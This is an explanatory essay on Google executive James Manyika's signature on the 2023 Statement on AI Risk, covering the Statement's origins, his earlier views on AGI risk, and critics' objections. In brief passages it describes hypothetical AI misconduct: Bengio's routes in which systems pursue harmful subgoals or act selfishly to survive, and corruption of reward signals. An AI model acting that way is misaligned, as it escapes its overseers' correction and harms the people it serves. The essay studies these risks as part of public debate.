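# James Manyika's signature on the 2023 Statement on AI Risk

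## What the Statement said and who signed it

James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, was among the first few hundred people to sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published on 30 May 2023. The Statement is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, wrote and hosts it. CAIS lists Manyika under "AI Scientists" as "SVP, Research, Technology and Society, Google-Alphabet".

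Manyika has a doctorate in AI and robotics from Oxford and spent most of his career at the consulting firm McKinsey. He joined Google in 2022 to lead its work on technology and society. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also put Manyika in charge of Google Research, whose work included algorithms, privacy, quantum computing, health, climate and responsible AI. Pichai assigned the company's next series of large AI models to Jeff Dean, whom he made chief scientist, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. When Manyika signed the Statement, he was running a big research organisation, but not the laboratory building Google's most powerful systems.

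### How CAIS made the Statement

The idea of using one sentence came from David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who also signed. CAIS wrote in a short preamble above the sentence that people were already discussing many urgent risks from AI but could find it difficult to speak up about the most severe ones, and that the Statement was meant to make this easier. CAIS also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Researchers who privately fear a catastrophe may all keep quiet because each supposes the others would think him a crank. A public list of names can make it easier for them to speak, because each sees the others on it and knows that they can see him.

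Hendrycks told the New York Times that the Statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). It is unclear whether Manyika was one of them, and he appears never to have publicly explained why he signed.

The sentence has only 22 words because Hendrycks wanted signatures from people who disagreed about what exactly might go wrong and what to do about it. He told Roose that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. According to Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, he also worried that people "might object to small details" in a longer text. He hoped the Statement would prompt other people to work on policy.

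CAIS first showed the text to a few well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to talk more freely about AI's dangers. The text then reached several of the large AI laboratories, where some employees signed it. Roose does not report how it reached Manyika.

There is no good reason to doubt that Manyika's signature is genuine. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its staff confirmed signers by email or through personal contact. Signers using the Center's form in 2024 had to enter their full name, work email address, title and affiliation, then answer a verification email.

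More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed at release, by Roose's count. A week later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) wrote in its newsletter that the signers came from more than two dozen countries, including China and Russia, and that philosophers, physicists and climate scientists had signed as well as AI researchers. Manyika signed early. A copy of the page from 31 May 2023 lists him eleventh, just after the cryptographer Martin Hellman. CAIS has since added a few later signers above him, including Bill Gates, and he is now fourteenth.

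### What a signer affirms

Read literally, the sentence commits a signer to the claims that AI carries some risk of human extinction and that reducing this risk deserves the sort of worldwide effort that pandemics and nuclear war call for. The signer does not give a probability or a date, explain how extinction would come about, propose a remedy, or say how much money or attention the problem should get compared with anything else.

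The Statement lists AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, which does not imply that the three risks are equally likely or equally urgent. CAIS went further in the headline of its press release, which described the AI risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose's opening paragraph put AI "on a par with" both of the other dangers. Manyika signed only the Statement, which uses neither phrase.

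A signer also doesn't have to think that extinction matters more than the damage AI systems already do. In the press release, CAIS called it crucial to address the harms people were already feeling, and in its newsletter it listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponization as further risks that needed attention. The Statement does not rank these against extinction.

The sentence doesn't give a probability of extinction, which is probably its most important omission. With about eight billion people alive, even a one in a thousand chance means an expected loss of eight million lives, which would be plenty to justify a global effort. A signer who believes that can therefore endorse the same sentence as someone who puts the chance at one in two. Signers' public estimates do vary a lot. Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, reports that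 Hinton puts the odds of extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which may well include outcomes short of extinction. Lila Ibrahim, who signed as chief operating officer of Google DeepMind, told Royle only that the chance is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess.

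Signers can also disagree about how AI might cause disaster. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) and is second on the list, has described several possible routes, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*. People might give an AI system a badly specified goal. The system might form subgoals that help it reach its target but do unacceptable harm. Later, something like evolutionary pressure might favour systems that act selfishly to survive. Someone could reject all of these and still sign if they thought AI could lead to disaster in some other way.

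Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic signatories, called the sentence "a tent large enough to include me". In a message quoted in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, he wrote that it "sounds true" whether a person thinks the problem is roughly, if not certainly, under control or expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans across most tasks, to kill everyone by default.

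At least one signatory did not think AI could wipe out humanity. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at Harvard, said so in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* two days after the Statement's release. He had taken the Statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear weapons, deserved serious effort but not panic. He conceded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and added that he should learn not to sign group statements. His name was still on the list of signatories in October 2024.

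Schneier's case is unusual, and most signers presumably meant what they signed. But it shows that a signature alone doesn't establish a detailed set of beliefs. Manyika's is consistent with any view from Ibrahim's "not zero" to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster.

### The contrast with the pause letter

Two months earlier another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had organised an open letter with a specific demand. According to Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*, the signers of this pause letter wanted every AI laboratory to stop for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing compliance. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium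 if the companies did not stop quickly. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed, including Elon Musk, but Roose notes that few came from the leading laboratories.

Pichai, Google's chief executive, would not commit the company to a pause. When podcast interviewers asked why he could not just email his engineers and tell them to stop, he answered that other companies might carry on and that he saw no way to pause effectively without governments. He liked the spirit of the letter and said that AI was too important not to regulate. When the interviewers raised the destruction of humanity, he agreed that it was within the range of possibilities. He had publicly accepted something close to the Statement's premise two months before the Statement appeared.

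If Manyika had signed the pause letter, he would have been calling on his own employer, Google, to halt work that its chief executive had just declined to halt, and outsiders could have checked, at least roughly, whether the company complied. The Statement contains no such demand, so a signer could keep funding, building and selling AI without contradicting it, as critics of the industry signers soon pointed out. Several people who had not signed the pause letter signed the Statement, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had complained that the earlier letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

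Signing still constrains what an executive can say later, though it constrains what he does much less. He can hardly dismiss extinction from AI as science fiction, or call it a matter for one company or one country, unless he publicly takes back his signature, as Schneier more or less did.

### The signers from Google

On the copy of the list from 31 May 2023, close to forty people have a position at Google or Google DeepMind beside their names. Many are research scientists. The best known are these, with the jobs they held at the time:

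| Signer | Position in May 2023 | How CAIS classes the signer |
|---|---|---|
| James Manyika | Senior vice president, Google | AI scientist |
| Marian Croak | Vice president for responsible AI, Google | Other notable figure |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | AI scientist |
| Lila Ibrahim | Chief operating officer, Google DeepMind | Other notable figure |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder and chief AGI scientist, Google DeepMind | AI scientist |
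| Ian Goodfellow | Principal scientist, Google DeepMind | AI scientist |
| David Silver | Researcher at Google DeepMind, professor at University College London | AI scientist |

Ibrahim is now Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer. Hassabis's role also changed in August 2026, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

Five of the seven worked at Google DeepMind, whose leaders had strong reasons to sign. Manyika and Croak worked elsewhere at Google. He was senior to Croak, whose field, Responsible AI, was one of the areas Pichai had put under Manyika the month before. Judging by the titles on the list, no Google signer outside DeepMind ranked higher than he did. By October 2024 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also listed Jay Yagnik and Yossi Matias, both Google vice presidents in research. Manyika drew little notice despite his seniority. The CAIS press release named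 Croak among the notable signers, as an inventor of internet telephony, but left Manyika out.

Manyika's place among the "AI Scientists" fits his doctorate, but it is unclear how much the label means. CAIS listed Altman, Ibrahim and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, under "Other Notable Figures". It also put Ray Kurzweil there, although he described himself as a principal researcher at Google. The 2024 sign-up form had the option "I am an AI scientist", so at least some signers seem to have chosen the category themselves. CAIS may have sorted the earliest names by hand.

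Pichai and Dean, two of Google's most prominent figures, do not appear in the copy from May 2023 or the one from October 2024. Both copies end with a "Show More" button, so it is not quite certain that the full list omits them. But CAIS put signers of comparable standing close to the top, and it would be odd for Google's chief executive to be listed several hundred names down.

Manyika signed in his own name, with his job listed, and nobody signed on behalf of Google. Every entry in the two copies is a person, and the form had no option for companies. CAIS wrote of "executives from" Google in its press release and did not claim the company's endorsement. But it did not add the note, common on open letters, that affiliations are only for identification, so a reader who saw "Google-Alphabet" beside a senior vice president's name might easily have taken the signature for the company's view.

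## What Manyika had said about AI's risks and benefits before he signed

Almost two years before he signed the Statement, Manyika argued on a podcast for working on existential risk, meaning extinction and other irreversible global catastrophes. He was still chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's economic research arm, at the time. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, released the episode, *James Manyika on Global Economic and Technological Trends*, on 6 September 2021.

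It was the host, Lucas Perry, who brought up catastrophic risks from technologies such as AI, more than an hour into the conversation. Perry had begun by asking for the world's most important problems, and Manyika named climate change, inequality and uneven economic development. He put climate change at the top of his list and called it "an existential challenge". He later added geopolitics and the role of technology, mentioning privacy and disinformation.

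### The argument from irreversibility

Manyika thought AGI was further off than many people supposed. He saw too many unsolved problems, such as how to make machines reason about cause and effect. But he refused to give a date, because someone might make a breakthrough within the decade. For *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) had asked a group of experts, including Manyika, when AGI would arrive. Manyika recalled that their answers ranged from 2029 to something like 500 years away.

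He then turned to the dangers that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had written about. He said these were "non-zero probability concerns", so "we should invest all effort into working on" them, although he was "not super worried about those any time soon". He had just put climate change first, so by "all effort" he probably meant serious effort.

Perry asked what the history of climate change could teach people about AI. Manyika answered that engineers usually try a new technology, see what fails and fix it, but that with AGI "we may not have the opportunity to iterate in that same way", because nobody could undo it. He cautiously drew a comparison with carbon dioxide, which is easy to put into the air and very hard to take out.

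Manyika said he worried that people might ignore AI's side effects, as they had ignored those of fossil fuels. He said there would be "overwhelming and compelling incentives" to deploy AI, including scientific breakthroughs, profits and economic growth, and that in the rush people might neglect the side effects without any malice. He wanted the researchers working on those problems to have funding and support.

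Manyika never set out these remarks as a single argument, but they can be put together as one:

1. People may one day build AGI, and nobody knows when.
2. They may be unable to undo it, or to learn from a first failure.
3. There is therefore some chance, above zero, of an existential catastrophe.
4. Companies and governments have strong reasons to hurry, and will neglect prevention unless somebody makes a point of supporting it.
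5. A catastrophe that large is worth serious effort to prevent even if it is unlikely.

The conclusion is that people should start working on prevention before AGI is close.

The fourth premise goes beyond what Manyika said, since the neglected side effects he listed were bias, inequality and lost jobs. It seems fair to extend his point to larger dangers, because a company that skips some testing gets all the profit from an early release but bears only a small part of a worldwide loss.

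The second premise explains how Manyika could be fairly calm about AGI and still want the work to begin. Engineers can't count on learning from early failures if the first serious one may leave no chance to recover, so a common reason to wait when a danger is distant doesn't apply.

It is also the easiest premise to dispute. Laboratories build many weaker systems on the way to AGI, and people can correct those when they fail. So there may be plenty of trial and error after all, if the lessons carry over to much more capable systems. Manyika did not say whether he thought they would, but he wanted researchers to work on safety problems in existing systems, such as corruption of the reward signal meant to measure how well a system is doing.

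A person could accept the argument without thinking the risk was high. Someone who accepted it in 2021 could have endorsed most of the 2023 Statement while still expecting AGI to be decades away and to turn out well.

### How much a small chance can justify

An example with invented numbers shows how even a low estimate of the risk can justify spending to reduce it. At the same 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills everyone, the expected loss is eight million lives. A $10 billion research programme that reduced the risk by a tenth would save an expected 800,000 lives, at $12,500 each. US regulators commonly treat preventing one death as worth $10 million or more, so the programme would be a bargain, even though humanity would very probably have survived without it.

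The result depends heavily on the first number. Here is the same programme with smaller chances of extinction:

| Chance of extinction (invented) | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 800,000 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 800 | $12.5 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 0.8 | $12.5 billion |

All three chances are "non-zero", but the programme is excellent value at the first, doubtful at the second and absurd at the third. Manyika's argument therefore holds only if the chance is above some threshold, and he gave no figure.

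It is hard to see where he could have got such a probability. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but there are no past extinctions from AI to count. An honest person might not know whether to say 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. The one-tenth reduction is just as uncertain, because safety research might achieve nothing, or might make AI more useful and bring AGI sooner.

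These doubts matter less to someone who is confident that the risk is well above one in a million, as many of the Statement's signers evidently are. Even then, the argument isn't enough to decide how much to spend. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war also have non-zero probabilities, and "all effort" can't go to every such risk. To divide a budget among the three, a government would have to know how much the next billion dollars would reduce each risk, which Manyika's remarks don't cover.

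### The *Dædalus* essay

Manyika moved to Google in January 2022. That April, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences published a volume of its journal *Dædalus* on AI and society, which he had edited. In his introduction, *Getting AI Right* (Manyika, 2022), he wrote that many researchers at the frontier of AI increasingly agreed on the need to prepare for powerful AGI, "whether it is imminent or not". The preparation should cover safety, control, governance and alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals and values that people intend).

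He was reporting other people's agreement there, but he largely shared their view. The day before the essay appeared, the venture capital firm Greylock published an interview in which he told the investor Reid Hoffman that AGI would probably take further conceptual breakthroughs, and that people would need to think about the implications of powerful systems well before anyone reached it.

Manyika told Perry on the podcast that people in a hurry might not pay attention. In *Dædalus* he went further, writing that competition among companies and countries "may get in the way of responsible approaches to AI", including on matters such as safety where rivals have to act together. A company that understands the danger may still release a product early because it expects to lose customers to a less careful rival, so more attention alone would not solve the problem. Manyika told Hoffman that the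 people leading AI development were "the good folks, so far", but that this might not last. He thought that standards agreed within the industry would not be enough and that clearer rules, possibly global ones, might be needed.

Manyika wrote much more in the essay about the harms AI systems already cause than about AGI. He expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, but he thought many workers would struggle with new skills and lower wages. He discussed how algorithms trained on skewed data can entrench discrimination, how people come to distrust systems they had no say in, and how a few companies and countries might end up with most of the benefits. The twenty-five essays he was introducing partly dictated his subjects, though he had invited the contributors. In *A Conversation with James Manyika on "AI & Society"*, an interview with the Academy, Struntz (2022) asked him what the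 volume had left out. He said it could have spent more time on the possibility of AGI, among other subjects.

Struntz also asked Manyika for one or two things that people had to get right. Manyika said first that powerful AI should be safe, should not cause or worsen harms such as bias, and should earn public trust. He said second that people should use AI where it could do the most good and share the gains widely. Unlike some later critics of the Statement, he evidently didn't see safety and bias as competing causes.

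Near the end of the *Dædalus* essay, Manyika discussed alignment. He wrote that some researchers thought worries about losing control of AI were overblown, while others thought existential danger was a long way off but research had to begin. He did not say which view he held, though the second is close to what he had told Perry. He did not mention researchers who thought the danger might be near.

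He then described a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people prefer and to learn it by watching what people do, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning. The idea is that a machine unsure of its goal has a reason to accept correction. Manyika cautioned that human preferences change and that somebody might build an AGI on quite different principles. He also cited the philosopher John Tasioulas, who argues that even a machine that perfectly satisfied people's preferences would not settle what they ought to prefer.

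Manyika gave "a conditional yes" to the question of whether AI was worth all this trouble, provided people confronted these hard problems and got them right. He thought stopping AI altogether was unrealistic, given the money at stake, the competition and the technology's usefulness. He also published a complaint, fairly pointed for a new senior vice president of Google, that too much of the world's talent and money was going into commercial applications and too little into the other things AI needed to be a net benefit.

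### "Bold and responsible"

At Google, Manyika kept talking about risk, but mostly about nearer and more familiar kinds. *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* (Robison, 2022) reported his remarks at a Fortune conference on 5 December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said that AI came with "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges", such as its effect on jobs, systems that do not work as expected, and deliberate misuse. He added that "many of us embrace regulation". Four years earlier, he had told Ford that somebody should be thinking about how to regulate AI, but that regulators should not start out aiming to stop it.

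The following month Google introduced the phrase that Manyika would repeat throughout 2023. It first appeared as "boldly and responsibly" in an open letter dated 16 January and signed by Manyika, Jeff Dean, Demis Hassabis, Marian Croak and Sundar Pichai (Manyika, Dean et al., 2023). Gerrit De Vynck, who profiled Manyika for the Washington Post later that year, traced the phrase to months of discussion among a small group of executives that included all five signatories. Of the five, Manyika, Hassabis and Croak later signed the Statement.

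The letter introduced a longer paper, Google's *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*, with a list of nine kinds of risk. They include inaccurate systems, unsafe deployment, harmful use, discrimination, cyberattacks, misinformation and growing inequality. Extinction and loss of control are absent, although the first item, AI that "does not perform as intended", is loose enough to cover almost anything. (Google has edited the paper since, so the original list may have been slightly different.)

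Manyika used "bold" to mean looking for the uses of AI that would benefit people most, and "responsible" to mean paying attention to the risks along the way. He later told De Vynck that being bold "doesn't mean hurry up". On 10 May 2023, the day he spoke at Google's annual developer conference, he published a blog post titled *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start* (Manyika, 2023). In it, he admitted a "natural tension" between the two but argued that a company could stay bold in the long run only if it had been responsible from the beginning.

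His best example was Universal Translator, an experimental service that dubs a video into another language and adjusts the speaker's lips to match. It could help students follow lectures in languages they don't speak, but it could also help a forger fake a video of a politician saying something they never said. Google built it anyway, added safeguards and let only approved partners use it. By restricting access, the company could get most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm. The phrase, which critics soon called a slogan, is less useful where no restriction would make a system safe enough, because it leaves open whether boldness or responsibility should then take priority.

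Interviewers gave Manyika openings to talk about catastrophe. He appeared in a 60 Minutes report that aired on 16 April, according to Quartz. In CBS News' transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, he explains that chatbots are not sentient and predicts that AI will change more than two-thirds of jobs. He calls the questions AI raises about human beings exciting, "but perhaps unsettling too". He doesn't mention extinction, though the programme was edited and he may have said more.

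Marketplace's *Google’s “bold and responsible” approach to AI* (2023) is an interview from the week of the developer conference. The radio host Meghan McCarty Carino told Manyika that some leaders in the field were "literally warning about destroying civilization" and asked what kept him up at night. He named false, toxic or biased outputs, misuse such as deepfakes, and indirect effects on society that nobody yet fully understood. Those indirect effects could include a catastrophe, but he gave no example.

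The second part of the interview, Marketplace's *A search for the right balance in building out AI* (2023), came out on 15 May. On the pause letter, Manyika said "I share many of those concerns", but that it wasn't clear to him that a pause was the way to address them. McCarty Carino asked whether a race with Microsoft and OpenAI was good for responsibility. "Well, I don't know about race," he replied, and said that Google was going at its own pace. A year earlier he had written of "intense competition" and warned that it could get in the way of safety. He may have thought Google was resisting that pressure, but he didn't repeat the warning when asked about a race.

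He also told Marketplace that Google would "course correct as we go". This is a sensible policy for a chatbot, because its makers can fix or withdraw it. But he had said in 2021 that people might not be able to rely on this kind of trial and error with AGI.

Two weeks later his name was on the Statement. He already believed that a small chance of catastrophe deserved serious work, and he didn't have to change his mind about a pause because the Statement didn't propose one. But as a Google executive he had been answering questions about AI's dangers by talking about bias, misinformation and misuse, and now he endorsed a sentence about extinction. He also ranked the problem higher than before, since nothing he had told Perry was as strong as calling it "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The rapid progress of the intervening months may have raised his estimate of the risk,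 but his reasons from 2021 would have been enough for him to sign.

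## Reactions to the industry signers, and their answers

Critics attacked the Statement the day CAIS published it, mostly targeting the executives who signed it rather than the professors. Early articles named Altman and Hassabis far more often than Manyika, who drew similar attention in August. But the objections to an executive's signature all apply to some degree to Manyika's.

### Whether the warning was advertising

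Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the Statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Two months earlier, the columnist Brian Merchant had argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023) that OpenAI's talk of danger made curious people want to try its products and made companies buy them for fear that their rivals would adopt them first. Merchant compared this to the automation of factories in the 1970s and 1980s, which, according to the historian David Noble, owed much to the same fear among managers. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated Merchant's argument in its report on the Statement.

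The fear of being left behind probably sells software. A manager who hears that AI can do half her department's work may well buy it before her competitors do. It is less clear why she would buy more after hearing that later systems might kill everyone. The warning might still impress investors, since a technology would have to be very powerful to cause human extinction.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for signs that talk of extinction had drawn money into AI. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings had caused this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation both for the money and for the alarm. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the group was not entirely disinterested.)

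Some of the companies with the most AI to sell also did not back the statement, which counts against the view that it was an advertisement. No leader from Meta signed. Microsoft's chief technology officer did, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

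The charge that these warnings are marketing is hard to disprove, because almost any warning from a company fits it. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took this for either a public-relations disaster or a calculated piece of marketing before the company sold shares to the public. Statements a person made before he had a product to sell are better evidence. Manyika called catastrophe from AI a "non-zero" concern in 2021, when he still worked for McKinsey. In the spring of 2023, interviewers raised catastrophe several times and he talked about errors and misuse, which makes it less likely that he wanted to use extinction to promote Google's products.

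In Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Hassabis says he "thought long and hard" about signing and would have liked an extra sentence about AI's benefits. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all. He had in mind Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta and thought people would simply build AI safely. Hassabis objected that nobody yet knew how to do that, and that other people might build it unsafely even if LeCun did not. He told Mallaby he had no idea how likely a catastrophe was or when it might happen, only that the chance was not zero.

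The executive's account fits CAIS's stated aim of making extreme risk a respectable subject, though an executive accused of marketing has an obvious interest in remembering a better motive. The account is not evidence about Manyika's motives. He had also used the word "non-zero", but people who agree about a risk can sign for different reasons.

### Whether it invited regulatory capture

The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted on Twitter that CAIS's funding was opaque, and speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers might be linked to executives' calls for regulation. CAIS did not immediately reply when the Los Angeles Times asked who funded it. The newspaper compared the executives' calls to those of social media companies such as Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then got "a seat at the table" when legislators wrote the laws.

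Altman had supported requiring companies to get a government licence before building the largest models. Suppose, for example, that the tests and lawyers for a licence cost $20 million. Google could easily afford that, but it might bankrupt a start-up. A rule seen as a burden on the industry could therefore protect its biggest companies from competition. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, made this point about the industry leaders who signed. They thought the proposals would cement the leaders' power, and they distrusted people who wanted to profit from bringing fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters".

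Fast Company drew a subtler version of the argument from remarks by Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation. Altman had asked the US Senate for regulation, but he had also threatened to withdraw OpenAI's services from the European Union if it "overregulated" AI. Perhaps he welcomed rules about distant dangers because Congress was unlikely to write them soon, and disliked rules about present harms because legislators could pass them quickly.

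The Statement, however, doesn't ask for any particular rule, and more than a hundred professors of AI signed it, most of whom had no company to protect. Swoboda and colleagues add that executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually played down the risks of their products. Frightening the public is an odd way to avoid regulation, so this is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies wanted no rules at all. It is a weaker answer to Kantrowitz's suspicion that they wanted to help write the rules, because public fear might have helped them do that.

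When Manyika signed the Statement, he was vice chair of the White House's AI advisory council. De Vynck reports that he and Kent Walker, who ran Google's lobbying and legal teams, had been meeting politicians in the United States and abroad to discuss regulation. He hardly needed the Statement to get their attention. But critics were worried about exactly this arrangement, in which a company executive advises the government on how to govern his industry. Manyika's signature can't show whether he used his access to policymakers for the public's benefit or for Google's. To judge that, one would have to look at which rules he and the company supported when governments proposed some.

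### Whether a believer would stop building

Whittaker, whom Google had pushed out in 2019, told Fast Company that if the Statement were not "just theater," the signers would "quit their jobs, unplug the data centers" and act to stop AI development. They were among the few people in the world with the power to do so. She compared them to a US president who puts out a statement asking somebody to issue an executive order.

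Lazar and colleagues presented the same thought as a dilemma. If the signers believe that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. If they believe that the danger is some way off, other risks from AI are more urgent and should come first. Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signers thought the danger was distant.

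Manyika had thought so in 2021, but he also argued that people might get no second chance with AGI, which was a reason to start early anyway. Lazar and colleagues partly agreed, since they wanted extreme risks to be part of the conversation without dominating it. Much of the disagreement is about what share of attention those risks should get.

An executive who thinks the danger is near has a harder case to make. The usual defence, which Pichai had given, is that rivals would carry on. Hassabis used it to explain to Mallaby why he had not signed the pause letter: "you need the whole world to pause, including China". He added that a long pause might make things worse, because chips would keep improving and many more people would be able to build dangerous systems when it ended. The race would then be harder to control than one among a few companies whose leaders knew each other.

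He may be right, but every company in the race can make the same argument, and if they all do, nobody slows down. The argument justifies carrying on only if the company makes the outcome safer by taking part than by leaving. An executive who relies on it should also be working hard for an agreement that would let everyone stop together.

That is awkward for some of the critics too. An executive who can't usefully stop alone has little choice but to ask governments to restrain everybody, and when he does, they accuse him of regulatory capture. Whittaker at least offered him an alternative, which was to resign. But resigning could also make things worse, because his replacement may worry less.

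Altman also argued in his defence that releasing AI early let his company make mistakes "while the stakes are fairly low". Merchant replied that this amounted to asking the public to trust OpenAI while it chased $1 billion in revenue. Manyika's "course correct as we go" is similar and open to the same reply. He did not run Google DeepMind and could not have unplugged its computers, but he could have resigned or publicly explained why he stayed.

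### Whether it distracted from present harms

Baker made what was probably the most common complaint, telling Popular Science that talk of hypothetical risks distracted the public and regulators from exploited labour, stolen data and the climate damage of AI's energy use. The editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that line.

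The best-argued version came from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, whose *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* objected directly to the words "global priority". Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google Research, was publicly disputing a sentence that Manyika, the head of his organisation, had signed.

They pointed out that governments pass only so many laws in a year, that funders have limited money, and that people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Making extinction a priority must therefore take attention and resources away from other problems. It could also lead to the wrong laws. A government that feared rogue superintelligence might restrict the open release of AI models, making the systems less transparent and helping a few companies gain a monopoly. They wanted some research on extinction to continue, but compared the risk to that of an asteroid strike,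 on which the world spends relatively little because it is so unlikely.

Hendrycks replied to the general complaint that societies "can manage multiple risks at once" and that the choice was "yes/and" rather than "either/or". He told Popular Science that both ignoring present harms and attending only to them would be reckless. When Fortune (2023) asked the environmentalist Bill McKibben whether his signature might draw attention away from climate change, he answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and was still hopeful.

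A person can say "yes/and" to two worries, but a ministry with ten AI specialists can't put all ten on both. Richards and colleagues are right about that limit. However, the share of resources that extinction risk should get depends largely on how likely extinction is, and they thought it extremely unlikely. Someone who put the chance at 1 in 100 could accept everything they wrote about limited resources and still want extinction risk near the top of the list.

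In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to human existence, about immediate risks such as bias or misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

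Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate risks is the test of the distraction objection:

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
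|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and these figures include a correction for testing many hypotheses at once. If the headlines distracted people, the effects should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, though only one clearly so. The one negative effect, a fall in perceived impact in the second study, just misses the usual threshold and did not recur in the larger third study. In the third study, people also rated immediate risks as more likely than existential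 ones, whichever headlines they had read.

There is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But the experiments can't show much about the objection Richards and colleagues raised. Participants could give every risk a high rating, which a legislature with a crowded timetable can't do. They also read a handful of headlines rather than months of coverage, and didn't have to decide what to fund. The experiments varied the subject of the headlines but not who gave the warning, so they don't test what an executive's signature adds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also treats the effects on funding, regulation and political agendas as open questions.

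The evidence on governments is looser. Swoboda and colleagues note that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risks. These governments plainly still addressed present harms. But nobody knows how many more laws on them would have passed without the warnings, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs.

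### The case against Manyika

The Washington Post published De Vynck's profile of Manyika in August 2023. It discussed his signature alongside his job of reassuring people about Google's AI, and included comments from several critics.

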